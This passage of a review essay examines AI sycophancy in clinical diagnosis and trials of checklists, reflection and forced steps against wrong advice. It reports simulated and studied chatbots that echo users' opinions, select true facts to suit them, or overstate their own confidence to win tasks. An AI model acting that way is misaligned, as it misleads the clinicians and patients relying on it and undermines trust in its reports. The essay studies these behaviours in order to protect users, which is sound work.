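3. The chatbot reports one fact. At a rate that the researchers set, it acts sycophantically and makes whichever report would most strengthen the opinion she just stated, even if the report is false. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
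4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The user starts out 50% sure of the wrong answer. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each rate of sycophancy from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer.

A naive user, who thinks the chatbot is impartial, almost never spiralled when it was. She spiralled significantly more often at a sycophancy rate of 0.1. At a rate of 1 she spiralled half the time, because the reports were unrelated to the facts and her first opinion decided the outcome. A chatbot that made up claims at random did less harm at the same rate, because its errors didn't depend on her opinions.

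Chandra and colleagues then simulated two remedies. The first was a factual sycophant, a chatbot that can report only true facts but still chooses the one that suits the user. Spirals became rarer but were still more frequent than with an impartial chatbot, even at a rate of 0.1. The clinical equivalent would be a tool that cites real papers, but only those that support the physician's view.

The second remedy was to inform the user. The informed user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but not how often it is sycophantic, so she estimates this rate from the conversation while trying to answer the question. She did much better than the naive user at every rate, but at rates from 0.1 to 0.5 she still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot. At rates of 0.6 and above, the risk fell because constant agreement is easy to notice. She then stopped relying on the chatbot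 and her belief stayed near 50%, so she avoided the false belief but was no better informed than at the start.

With both remedies in place, spirals were still more common than at baseline at rates of 0.2 and above. The factual chatbot misled the informed user more than the one that made things up, probably because a selection of true facts leaves fewer signs of bias. Chandra and colleagues compare this to a known economics result that a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even if the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence.

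The informed user's remaining risk is small, however, because Bayes' rule limits it. If a user starts at 50% confidence and correctly understands the chatbot's strategy, her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues argue that even this small risk matters for a product with a billion users. For a hospital, the missing warnings in the two-diagnosis example are the bigger problem, because they cause errors at ordinary levels of confidence.

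Detection may also become harder as models improve. Chandra and colleagues used 2025 research to estimate real sycophancy rates at roughly 50% to 70%. The two newest models tested by Manoranjan and colleagues adopted plausible wrong diagnoses much less often than that. The measures aren't equivalent, but if they are roughly comparable, current models do less harm and also give users fewer chances to notice the sycophancy.

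*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models a related problem, in which a user decides whether to hand tasks to an AI after hearing how confident it is, and the AI earns a fee for every task it gets. A language model in the AI's role claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. A user who believed these claims lost 68% of the benefit she would have had from an honest AI. If she had known exactly how the AI exaggerated, she could have recovered 29% of that loss. She could not have recovered the other 71%, however sceptical she was, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed. This AI overstated its ability rather than echoing anyone's opinion, but the same limit applies to sycophancy.

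### Doubting agreement or doubting the AI

Real users are unlikely to do these calculations, and several experiments suggest that they make the naive user's mistake. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a physician who counts test results she has seen twice because she doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already takes them into account. Economists call this correlation neglect. An echoed error is an extreme case, since the AI only repeats her own opinion. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) summarises an experiment in which professional radiologists neglected the overlap between their own information and an AI's predictions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI was right 75% of the time whether its components agreed or conflicted, yet participants followed its advice more when the components agreed.

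People also tend to give AI too little weight, which partly offsets their double-counting of shared evidence. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with an AI's help. They estimated that participants gave the AI's evidence only 0.285 of the weight it deserved. In their model, some distrust can protect a user who double-counts, so full trust isn't always best.

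But this distrust also applies to objections. If the physician in the two-diagnosis example gave the AI 0.285 of its proper weight, its agreement would raise her confidence from 60% to 69%, which is correct at s = 0.5. An objection should lower her confidence to 27% but would leave it at about 50%, so she might well keep a wrong diagnosis, as physicians often did in the skin-lesion data of Wies and colleagues.

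A warning that AI is unreliable could therefore do harm if users respond by discounting everything it says. These calculations favour a narrower warning to give little weight to the AI's agreement and full weight to its objections. They don't show whether people can follow such advice, which experiments with warning labels can test.

### Short conversations, further tests and a third diagnosis

The simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model talks for 100 rounds about a yes-or-no question and has no other source of information, and none of these features describes a clinician very well.

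A spiral takes many rounds because each fact is weak evidence. A naive user needs 12 more misleading facts than correct ones to reach 99% confidence in the false claim, and after three misleading facts she is only at 77%. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed patients' chatbot conversations from 956 clinic visits and found that 81.5% of the conversations consisted of a single message and reply. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two randomised trials and found that physicians mostly pasted in the whole case or typed short searches. A pasted case gives the AI nothing to echo unless it contains someone's opinion.

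Short conversations aren't necessarily safe, though, because a clinical argument can be much more persuasive than the facts in this simulation. If the physician in the example starts at 60% and treats three agreements as three independent opinions, each 80% reliable, she reaches 99%. Even a single agreement can take the place of a warning. Real conversations provide some evidence for the feedback loop. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model in which user and chatbot amplify each other's false beliefs fitted chat logs better than one in which only the user influences the chatbot. The logs came from people with delusions, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient, so they are weak evidence of how clinicians would behave.

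A clinician can also check an AI's answer against test results and with colleagues. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) added outside evidence to a model inspired by Chandra and colleagues' work. Strong, genuine evidence could reverse a false belief, but this was harder when the chatbot selected every fact to suit the user. Their model is more optimistic about users in one respect, because it multiplies the chatbot's tendency to echo by the user's fondness for flattery, so a user who is indifferent to flattery stops the loop completely. This is an assumption of the model, not a finding, and even if the loop stopped, the user still wouldn't hear the objection the chatbot left out.

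AI advice can reduce a clinician's incentive to order tests. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, show this by modeling a clinician who reasons perfectly but must spend time and effort on tests. Of her patients, 30% have a mild condition that treatment improves slightly (+1 point), 60% have a condition that treatment makes worse (−3), and 10% have a severe condition that treatment improves a lot (+3). Untreated patients score 0. Without AI, she finds testing worthwhile, and the average result is 0.36 points per patient.

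Now an AI identifies the severe cases without error, and the clinician treats those patients. For everyone else, further tests are no longer worth the effort, so she stops testing and withholds treatment, and some patients with the mild condition lose a benefit they would have had. The average result falls by 17.6%, to 0.30, although the AI was always right and she responded rationally. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen with only two possible conditions, as long as the clinician interprets the advice correctly. A yes-or-no model therefore misses one way an AI can do harm. Sycophantic agreement could also discourage testing, though it would give the clinician less reason to stop.

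Ghosh and colleagues also suggest that users can detect empty agreement by opening separate conversations and leaning in a different direction in each. In the two-diagnosis example at s = 0.5, the physician would propose the first condition in one conversation and the second in another. For 50 of the 100 patients, the AI would agree with her both times, and she would know that its support meant nothing. If she tested those 50, she would catch 20 of the 24 errors that the AI had supported, whereas the physician who distrusted all agreement had to test 78 patients to catch all 24. The method is less reliable if the AI's answers also vary for other reasons, as they did in several of the tests without human users. It also produces no additional objections. The AI still opposes only 16 of the 40 wrong diagnoses, whereas it would oppose 32 if it gave a blind second opinion.

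## Trials of checklists, forced alternatives and timeouts in medicine

Physicians overlook things they know, and a checklist or a pause might make them look again. Medical researchers began testing this idea years before chatbots, mostly by giving students and junior doctors written or computer-based cases and counting correct diagnoses. Participants worked without an AI, so the trials measure how many errors a forced step removes when no adviser is agreeing with the physician.

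### Checklists

The table of trials in AHRQ's *Content-Specific Checklists* includes only one from a clinical setting, by Ely and Graber (2015). They randomly assigned 14 physicians in an emergency department and a same-day clinic in Iowa to work as usual or to use checklists. Each checklist covered one symptom, such as dizziness, and listed an average of 22 possible diagnoses, with marks beside those that physicians often miss and those that are dangerous to miss. Physicians in the checklist group examined the patient, stated a diagnosis and then read the checklist aloud, usually with the patient listening. A month later the researchers used medical records and phone calls to find out which diagnoses were wrong.

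Across 100 patients, physicians with checklists considered almost twice as many diagnoses as the others (6.5 against 3.4). Their error rate was 11.2%, compared with 17.8%, but the trial recorded only 17 errors in all, and chance could easily explain the gap. To detect a halving of the error rate from 20%, Ely and Graber would have needed 230 patients in each group. What happened during the readings is more informative. In 53 readings, one physician corrected a wrong diagnosis, after the card brought up medicines as a cause of swollen legs, and nobody gave up a correct one. At 80 seconds per reading, that is about 70 minutes of reading for one corrected error. (Physicians who knew that a checklist was coming may also have thought harder beforehand, which this count would miss.)

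A list of diagnoses helps little if the right one isn't on it. In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues asked 90 medical students in Berlin to diagnose six simulated emergency patients who were short of breath. The students could order any of 30 tests. One group worked without help. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered, which is a form of forced alternative. A third group got the same instruction and a list of 17 diagnoses, which they knew might be incomplete. The list included the right diagnosis for three of their six cases.

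| Condition | Right diagnosis among those the student wrote down | Right final diagnosis | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 49% | 2 min 59 s |
| Write down and rank alternatives | 69% | 53% | 3 min 28 s |
| The same, with a list that lacked the right diagnosis | 66% | 43% | 4 min 20 s |
| The same, with a list that contained it | 89% | 75% | 3 min 52 s |

Only the list containing the right diagnosis did significantly better than no help. Taken at face value, the figures imply that a list does more good than harm if it contains the answer in at least a fifth of cases, but the drop to 43% could be due to chance, as could the four-point gain from writing down alternatives. In at least 16% of their cases, the students who only had to list alternatives wrote down the right diagnosis and then chose another. More tests might have helped them recognize the right one, but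 neither the instruction to list alternatives nor the lists changed how many tests students ordered.

AHRQ divides diagnostic checklists into content-specific ones, which name diagnoses or findings to look for, and process-focused ones, which ask general questions such as whether the physician took a complete history. In one of two trials that compared them directly, Shimizu and colleagues (2013) gave medical students easy and difficult written cases. In the difficult cases, a list of possible diagnoses improved accuracy, but a general checklist meant to counter biased thinking did not. In the easy cases, using a checklist made the students less accurate.

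Sibbald and colleagues (2019) made the same comparison with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. After a lesson, 61 trainee doctors each interpreted 20 ECGs and then checked every answer. One group used a debiasing checklist, another used a list of ECG features such as rate and rhythm, and a control group had only an instruction to review their answers carefully. Neither checklist did significantly better than the instruction. The trainees changed 97 of their 1,220 interpretations, and those 97 averaged 1.87 errors before the change and 1.86 after.

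Half of these ECGs were designed to mislead, some by including a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the patient's history, such as a request to rule out atrial fibrillation when the patient had a different, milder irregularity. Trainees made 1.08 errors on the misleading ECGs, compared with 0.67 on the others. The debiasing group had just had a lesson on confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes, and their checklist reminded them of it for every ECG. But they made no fewer errors on the misleading ECGs than the other trainees did.

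Sibbald's team had better results in earlier trials. In one that AHRQ lists, cardiology fellows made 0.39 errors per ECG with the content checklist and 1.04 without it. The ECGs in at least one earlier trial were harder, which left more errors to correct. The team's checklist for examining the heart raised residents' accuracy from 46% to 51%, but only if they could get more information about the patient while using it. This fits the mathematical argument that a second look helps most if it brings in new evidence.

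Al-Khafaji, Townshend and colleagues, in *Checklists to reduce diagnostic error*, reviewed 25 different checklists. Fourteen studies had measured their effect on diagnosis. Seven found an improvement, six found none and one had mixed results. Checklists that included concrete tasks, such as measuring the intervals on an ECG, reduced errors in five of seven studies, and those directed at the clinician's thinking did so in four of ten. (Some checklists belong to both groups.) With so few studies, the difference could be chance, and four of the five successes with concrete tasks came from Sibbald's team. Reading an ECG or an X-ray also has a fixed sequence of steps that a list can follow, unlike deciding why someone has a headache.

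### Forced questions and alternatives

The most common question on process-focused checklists is "What else can it be?" AHRQ points out that clinicians must then re-examine their own work without any hint of what they may have missed. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested a more elaborate version called SLOW. Its four letters stand for questions about whether the doctor is sure and why, what is lacking in the data, what would follow if the opposite were true, and what the worst case is.

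The trial ran online and used ten cases, each written to trigger a particular bias. Participants with SLOW solved 2.8 cases on average, and those without it solved 3.1. O'Sullivan and Schofield had planned for 168 participants and a gain of about one case in ten. They ended up with only 76 (the paper also gives 74 and 78) because three quarters of the people who started dropped out or gave unusable answers. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.94 fewer cases to 0.45 more, which excludes the gain they hoped for unless the dropouts distorted the comparison.

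SLOW didn't reliably slow people down. The group that used it took 8% longer over the cases, but the difference could be due to chance, and O'Sullivan and Schofield wonder whether some participants just clicked through the prompts. In separate interviews, doctors and students who thought aloud while using SLOW liked it and felt it improved their reasoning. O'Sullivan and Schofield judged some of the treatment plans to be safer, even where the diagnosis was still wrong. That could matter for the patient with the sudden headache, since a physician who writes "migraine" but orders a scan will find the bleed. The trial counted only correct answers, so it couldn't confirm that the plans were safer.

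Teaching the method in advance did no better in a trial by Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*. In a 90-minute seminar, 145 final-year medical students learned to recognise and practised countering two biases: stopping the search after finding a first diagnosis, and choosing a common disease because it comes to mind easily. A control group of 46 students, who were not randomly assigned but came from later rotations, studied on their own. Both groups took a computer-based exam more than three weeks after the seminar.

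In Sherbino and colleagues' trial, 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for the second diagnosis in cases that had two. When the right answer was a rare disease, 45% of each group found it. The trial also included cases with only one diagnosis, to test whether the training made students search too much. It didn't, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second diagnosis that wasn't there. Both groups were therefore more likely to report a second diagnosis when there was none than to look for one when there was, and urging them to keep looking would not have fixed that. The trial was large enough to detect a difference of 20 percentage points, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

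Other results are more favourable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals learned about thinking errors and ways to counter them. They then made fewer mistakes than the control group on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children, although the cases tested for the same errors the training had covered. *Toward Safer Diagnoses* (2026) recommends checklists such as TWED, which covers threats to life or limb, what else could be wrong, the evidence, and factors such as tiredness. In the first trial of TWED, users scored 18.5 out of 50, compared with 12.5 for the control group. According to Al-Khafaji and colleagues, a similar trial with twice as many cases found no improvement.

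The 2016 review by Lambe and colleagues found three trials of cognitive forcing, all with positive results. In two, participants who had to consider alternatives made more accurate diagnoses than those who gave their first impression or had no specific instruction. In one of these two trials, their confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. In the third trial, practising doctors in Israel became significantly more accurate when they reconsidered a case with a misleading detail left out, but a warning to watch for misleading details made no difference.

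### Pauses, second looks and structured reflection

In this research, a diagnostic timeout is usually one item in a longer procedure, so its own effect is hard to isolate. Shimizu's unsuccessful debiasing checklist included one. Al-Khafaji and colleagues also describe a randomised trial of an ECG checklist combined with a diagnostic pause. Participants corrected 27% of their errors with the checklist and 4% without it, which suggests that most of the benefit came from the checklist.

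Trials of simpler instructions also mostly found little or no improvement in accuracy. Lambe and colleagues found seven studies that told participants how to think, such as slowly and analytically or quickly and by first impression, and five of them found no significant difference in accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues (2015) let doctors review written cases and revise their diagnoses. The doctors changed about 8% of their diagnoses, the same share as in the ECG trial, and accuracy barely improved. They tended to revise diagnoses that had taken them longer to make, which suggests that they went back to cases where they already had doubts. A physician would probably not doubt an error that the AI had echoed, because he has just heard that he is right.

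Structured reflection, which Mamede and Schmidt developed, is more demanding than a pause. The physician has to sort the findings into those that support the leading diagnosis and those that count against it, then do the same for the alternatives. In the headache case, a history of migraine would support the leading diagnosis and the sudden onset would count against it. All five trials of guided reflection in the review by Lambe and colleagues found some benefit, though one found it only in complex cases. Results for medical students were mixed. Mamede and Schmidt's team was involved in most of these trials.

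In one later trial, *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, students kept their first diagnosis in 83% of cases. When they changed it, they were as likely to abandon a correct diagnosis as a wrong one. Requiring more alternatives didn't increase the number of corrections. As in the Berlin experiment, the students could often name the right alternative but still preferred their first diagnosis.

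*From Classroom to Clinic*, a review of orthopaedic education, summarises a trial that comes closer to the problem of a bad adviser. In the trial, 79 residents read cases that included a diagnosis suggested by a referring doctor. Reflection reduced the share of misleading suggestions they accepted from 25.9% to 17.6%. According to the review, reflection also improved accuracy when the suggestion was correct, with figures of 62.0% and 49.1%, but this is not certain. If the review gives both pairs of numbers in the same order, reflection lowered accuracy from 62.0% to 49.1% when the suggestion was correct, and the residents had only become more sceptical of every suggestion.

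*Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions*, another summary, has a similar problem. It reports that reflection helped residents overcome bias, with odds ratios of 2.03 for second-year and 2.31 for first-year residents, which would mean that reflection roughly doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. But the confidence intervals are symmetrical around these figures, which is typical of average scores and unusual for odds ratios. The figures may therefore be average scores, and the true effect may be much smaller.

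The best overall estimate comes from *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), a meta-analysis of 29 studies that included checklists, forcing and reflection. It expresses the effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the typical spread of scores within them:

g = (average with tool − average without tool) / standard deviation

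When three studies in which participants had first trained with the tool were excluded, g was 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, that is a gain of 4 points, for example from 60% to 64% of cases correct. A separate meta-analysis of reflection alone found a g of 0.38, or 7 to 8 points on the same assumption. The 2022 meta-analysis found no type of tool, participant or case for which the benefit was significantly larger.

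### Why the reviews disagree

Read alone, the review by Lambe and colleagues suggests that forcing and reflection work and are nearly ready for medical schools to adopt. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, write that general training in reflective thinking has repeatedly failed to improve diagnosis. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for emergency medicine residents, calls the evidence mixed but on balance favourable. All three draw on overlapping research, and several choices explain most of their disagreement.

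The comparison group probably matters most. Many of the favourable trials compared reflection with an instruction to give the first diagnosis that came to mind. Physicians don't normally work under such an instruction, and it may have made the control group perform worse than usual, so reflection could have beaten it without improving on ordinary practice. Lambe and colleagues acknowledge that the trials also don't separate the effect of a structured method from that of spending more time on a case. In the Berlin experiment, where the control group worked as it liked, listing alternatives had little effect.

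In the review by Al-Khafaji and colleagues, four of the five studies that compared the same people's accuracy before and after using a checklist found a clear improvement, but only two of the six randomised trials did. Participants in a before-and-after study get a second look at the case as well as a checklist, so it's unclear which of them helped.

Researchers have also measured success differently. Lambe and colleagues found six studies of teaching. The three that measured diagnostic accuracy, use of mental shortcuts or error detection found no significant effect. The other three, which used questionnaires about thinking styles or knowledge of biases, all found gains. A reviewer who accepts a variety of outcomes, as Ginsburg does, will therefore be more optimistic than one who accepts only correct diagnoses.

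Lambe and colleagues finished their search in February 2015, so they could not include the trials of SLOW, the 2019 ECG trial, the Berlin experiment or the later trial of reflection in students, most of which were disappointing. The small average gain in the 2022 meta-analysis is a better guide than either extreme, but it too comes mainly from experiments with test cases and may not carry over to a busy shift.

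### Biased thinking or missing knowledge

The trials bear on a dispute about why physicians get diagnoses wrong. One explanation is cognitive bias, meaning fast thinking that slow thinking fails to check. Ginsburg teaches that most medical errors arise this way, from faulty thinking by doctors who had the necessary knowledge. The other explanation is that the doctor never had the necessary knowledge or can't retrieve it for the case at hand. A pause gives a physician the chance to correct herself if the bias explanation is right, but if the knowledge explanation is right, she will spend the pause going over the same incomplete knowledge.

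Reviews of real errors offer some support for the bias account, but the reviewers know how each case ended. Lambe and colleagues cite estimates that cognitive factors play a part in about three quarters of diagnostic errors, and data from internal medicine in which doctors more often put information together wrongly than lacked it. Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked experts on diagnostic error to identify biases in written accounts of a physician's workup. The experts hardly agreed on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the physician's reasoning was the same.

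Experiments are better evidence for bias. In trials by Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues, physicians who had studied one disease were more likely to diagnose it later in patients with similar symptoms but a different illness. They hadn't lost any knowledge in between, so missing knowledge can't explain the increase. The trap cases in the ECG trial also show that a wrong suggestion can mislead trained people, although some of those ECGs may have been harder for other reasons. Defenders of the knowledge account reply that researchers built these cases to produce errors, so the results are weak evidence of how often bias causes errors in practice. Remembering a recent similar case can also help if the new patient has the same disease.

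Norman, Pelaccia, Wyer and Sherbino are the leading defenders of the knowledge account. As Hanhart and Zohar summarise their argument, fast and slow thinking are by-products of the kind of knowledge a person retrieves, and telling someone to consider alternatives is useless unless they know which alternatives are plausible and when. Several experiments found that instructions to be thorough or to hurry did not change accuracy, though severe time limits increased errors among novices. Correct diagnoses also tend to be faster, but this is weaker evidence because easy cases are both quicker and more often solved. In the ECG trial, experienced trainees made 0.60 errors per ECG and novices 1.52, a far larger difference than any checklist produced.

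The knowledge account also explains why, in the Berlin experiment, a list helped if it contained the answer, but an instruction to list alternatives without supplying any didn't. Hanhart and Zohar also use it to explain the success of structured reflection, which in their view works by making physicians apply specific knowledge to the findings of the case.

There are two good replies to the view that these errors come from missing knowledge. O'Sullivan and Schofield say that their cases required no advanced knowledge, yet doctors at every level got most of them wrong. The students in Berlin often had the right diagnosis on their own list and rejected it. A defender of the knowledge account can answer that knowing a disease's name is different from knowing how to recognise it. That seems right, but it makes the account hard to refute, because any mistake can then count as missing knowledge.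 Sherbino and colleagues suggest that experienced physicians may benefit more from forcing than students do, because they rely more on fast thinking. AHRQ reports some evidence against this, since checklists helped novices more than experts. Most of the trials tested students and trainees, so they can't settle whether experienced physicians benefit more.

Bias and missing knowledge probably both cause errors, and nobody has measured how much each contributes. But the trials favour designing forced steps to address missing knowledge. Asking "Did the headache begin suddenly?" is better than asking "Could you be biased?" because it works both for a physician who has forgotten that sudden onset matters and for one who was in a hurry.

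### What the results mean for an adviser that agrees

None of these trials gave participants an adviser that could hear their opinion and repeat it. Some did include a misleading suggestion, in the patient's history or from a referring doctor, which resembles wrong advice from an AI. Residents who reflected accepted about a third fewer misleading referral diagnoses, but the debiasing checklist didn't help when ECGs came with misleading histories. Experiments with forced steps in AI software test more directly whether such steps counter wrong AI advice.

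The outlook is worse when the model echoes a clinician's own error. Even without an adviser, people who reconsidered a diagnosis usually kept it, and a model's agreement would probably make them more reluctant to change it. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* argues that a short delay or a forced list of alternatives may be enough to weaken anchoring (attachment to a first impression), but that confirmation bias calls for a deliberate search for evidence against the leading diagnosis. Because the model's echo confirms the clinician's diagnosis, a timeout alone is unlikely to correct the error.

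The effects are also discouragingly small. In the two-diagnosis example, automatic agreement half the time added 10 wrong diagnoses per 100 patients. A forced step that raised accuracy by 4 percentage points, about what the 2022 meta-analysis implies, would offset fewer than half of them. Both figures depend on assumptions, and a physician using an AI that echoes them has more errors left to correct, so a forced step could help more than it did in the trials.

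Findings about checklists of possible diagnoses apply more directly to chatbots, because a chatbot's ranked list is in effect a checklist written for one patient. Kämmer and colleagues found that a checklist helped only if it contained the correct diagnosis. Most of the models tested by Lopez and colleagues omitted the correct diagnosis more often when they were given a clinician's mistaken reasoning. A fixed card that lists haemorrhage as a cause of sudden headache contains no information about the patient, but it has the advantage over a chatbot that it doesn't change with the physician's opinion.

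In the Israeli trial, removing a misleading detail helped doctors and a warning didn't, which indirectly supports using a blind second opinion. In a conversation with a sycophantic model, the misleading detail is the physician's own diagnosis. Leaving it out of the prompt might help the model as removing the detail helped the doctors, but the physician would still know his own diagnosis and would still have to change his mind when the model disagreed.

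Structured reflection needs to be changed before anyone uses it alongside a chatbot, so that physicians list the findings against their diagnosis themselves, from the patient's notes, before they open the chatbot. Participants in the trials worked out these findings on their own, but a busy physician could ask the chatbot to list them in the same conversation in which he had said the patient had a migraine. A sycophantic model might leave out the headache's sudden onset or explain it away, and he would complete the exercise without weighing the one fact that should have changed his mind.

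## Experiments with forced steps against wrong AI advice

Researchers in human-computer interaction have added forced steps like those in the medical trials to software that gives advice, and counted how often people followed wrong suggestions. Most participants were lay people doing short tasks with a known right answer. These participants resemble the first physician in the headache case.

### Three ways to interrupt a suggestion

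Much of the later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who showed 199 people photographs of meals. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both and estimated the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

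Two versions of the software showed participants the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Three others added a forced step first. One hid the suggestion until participants clicked a button, one made them wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the image, and one made them answer before seeing the suggestion, then let them change their answer (committing first). Another group worked without AI. The table shows how participants chose the ingredient to remove when the AI was wrong.

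| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

Participants followed wrong suggestions a quarter less often with forced steps. Wrong advice had lowered accuracy by 41 percentage points, and the forced steps recovered 19 of them, but participants still did much worse on questions with wrong advice than people who had no AI. The three designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so this experiment gives no reason to prefer committing to an answer first over waiting 30 seconds.

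Participants rated the forced designs as more complex, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but chance could explain those differences. A correlation provides better evidence of a trade-off. Participants who trusted and liked the system they used more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of completely correct answers (ingredient and replacement) from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half. In the other half it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both halves gained about equally on the choice of ingredient alone. Forcing also reduced trust in the system more among the higher scorers. The trait may matter less elsewhere, since Cau (2025)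 found no significant difference in accuracy between people with high and low need for cognition who judged loan applications with AI advice.

### What happens to correct advice

A step that made people reject everything would reduce overreliance to zero. Buçinca and colleagues don't report separately how often participants followed correct suggestions, but their other figures allow an estimate. Across all questions, participants picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with a forced step and 56% without one. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong,

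accuracy when the AI is right = (overall accuracy − 0.25 × accuracy when the AI is wrong) / 0.75

When the AI was right, performance therefore works out to (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75, or 67%, with a forced step, and (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75, or 72%, without one. The forced step raised performance by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. Correct suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones, so the two effects nearly cancelled out, which would explain why overall performance didn't improve.

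On these figures, a forced step raises accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. With an AI that is wrong one time in twenty, it would lower accuracy by about 4 points. The estimate is rough because it comes from rounded averages and assumes that people would treat a better AI the same way. It also counts all errors equally, although an emergency department might accept several unnecessary scans to avoid missing one bleed. Still, it suggests that a forced step helps less when the AI is more accurate, which matters for the models of late 2026 because on many tasks they make fewer mistakes than this simulated AI did.

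*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) measured both kinds of error directly. It gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to count by eye. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly good or bad, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify it, and a third saw the words the model was least sure of highlighted in red. The fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer, which they had to work out themselves. Because every group answered alone first, the results show what each added step contributes beyond that.

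On the logic questions, participants who disagreed with wrong advice still switched to it 56% of the time in the plain group. Highlighting reduced this to 38% and leaving out the answer to 37%. Both groups also followed correct advice less often, although chance could explain those drops. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of correct to wrong advice followed. That result is fragile because it rests on two questions, is one of many comparisons, and didn't recur in the jar task. In that task, leaving out the final number reduced the share of people who moved towards a bad estimate from 85% to 57%, but it also reduced the share who moved towards a helpful one from 91% to 67%. None of the steps significantly changed the accuracy of final answers in either task.

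A short lesson about AI did worse in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025), which tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. Half spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well. The others read only a brief introduction. All then saw eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to use it. Four of the solutions were wrong. Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong solutions, compared with 56% in the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. They also rejected 37% of the correct solutions, compared with 19% in the control group, a statistically significant difference.

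The lesson probably lowered students' scores by about 0.6 puzzles out of eight. The lesson group accepted about 0.3 fewer of the four wrong solutions than the control group did, but across both groups only a third of the students who rejected a wrong solution then found the right answer. The lesson group also rejected about 0.7 more of the four correct solutions, and each of those rejections guaranteed an error because the software removed ChatGPT's answer from the remaining options. The experiment was very small, however, and Puppart and Aru excluded five people who had rushed through the text.

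The next table covers all three experiments. The last column shows the share of correct advice that people followed minus the share of wrong advice they followed. If people only become warier, both shares fall and the difference stays about the same. The difference grows if they get better at telling good advice from bad.

| Experiment | Version | Followed correct advice | Followed wrong advice | Difference (points) |
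|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buçinca and colleagues, first choice | Suggestion shown at once | 72% (estimate) | 64% | 8 |
| | Forced step | 67% (estimate) | 48% | 19 |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| | Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| | Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| | Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 21 |
| Puppart and Aru | Brief introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 |
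| | Lesson | 63% | 49% | 14 |

Forced steps at the moment of decision seem to have made people somewhat better at telling correct AI advice from wrong, while the lesson seems to have made them worse at it. In Puppart and Aru's data, students who took longer over solutions rejected more of them, whether the solutions were correct or wrong.

Other attempts to make people sceptical have also disappointed. TRR 318's *Study published do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a notice from a German research group, describes two experiments by Peters and Scharlau in which people classified images with an AI whose advice got steadily worse. Calls for scepticism tended to lower their performance. But Puppart and Aru cite two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce overreliance, both with AI systems other than ChatGPT. And in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*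 (2026), teaching students about AI improved how they regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Four minutes of reading may tell people that an AI makes mistakes without teaching them how to find one.

### When checking is worth the effort

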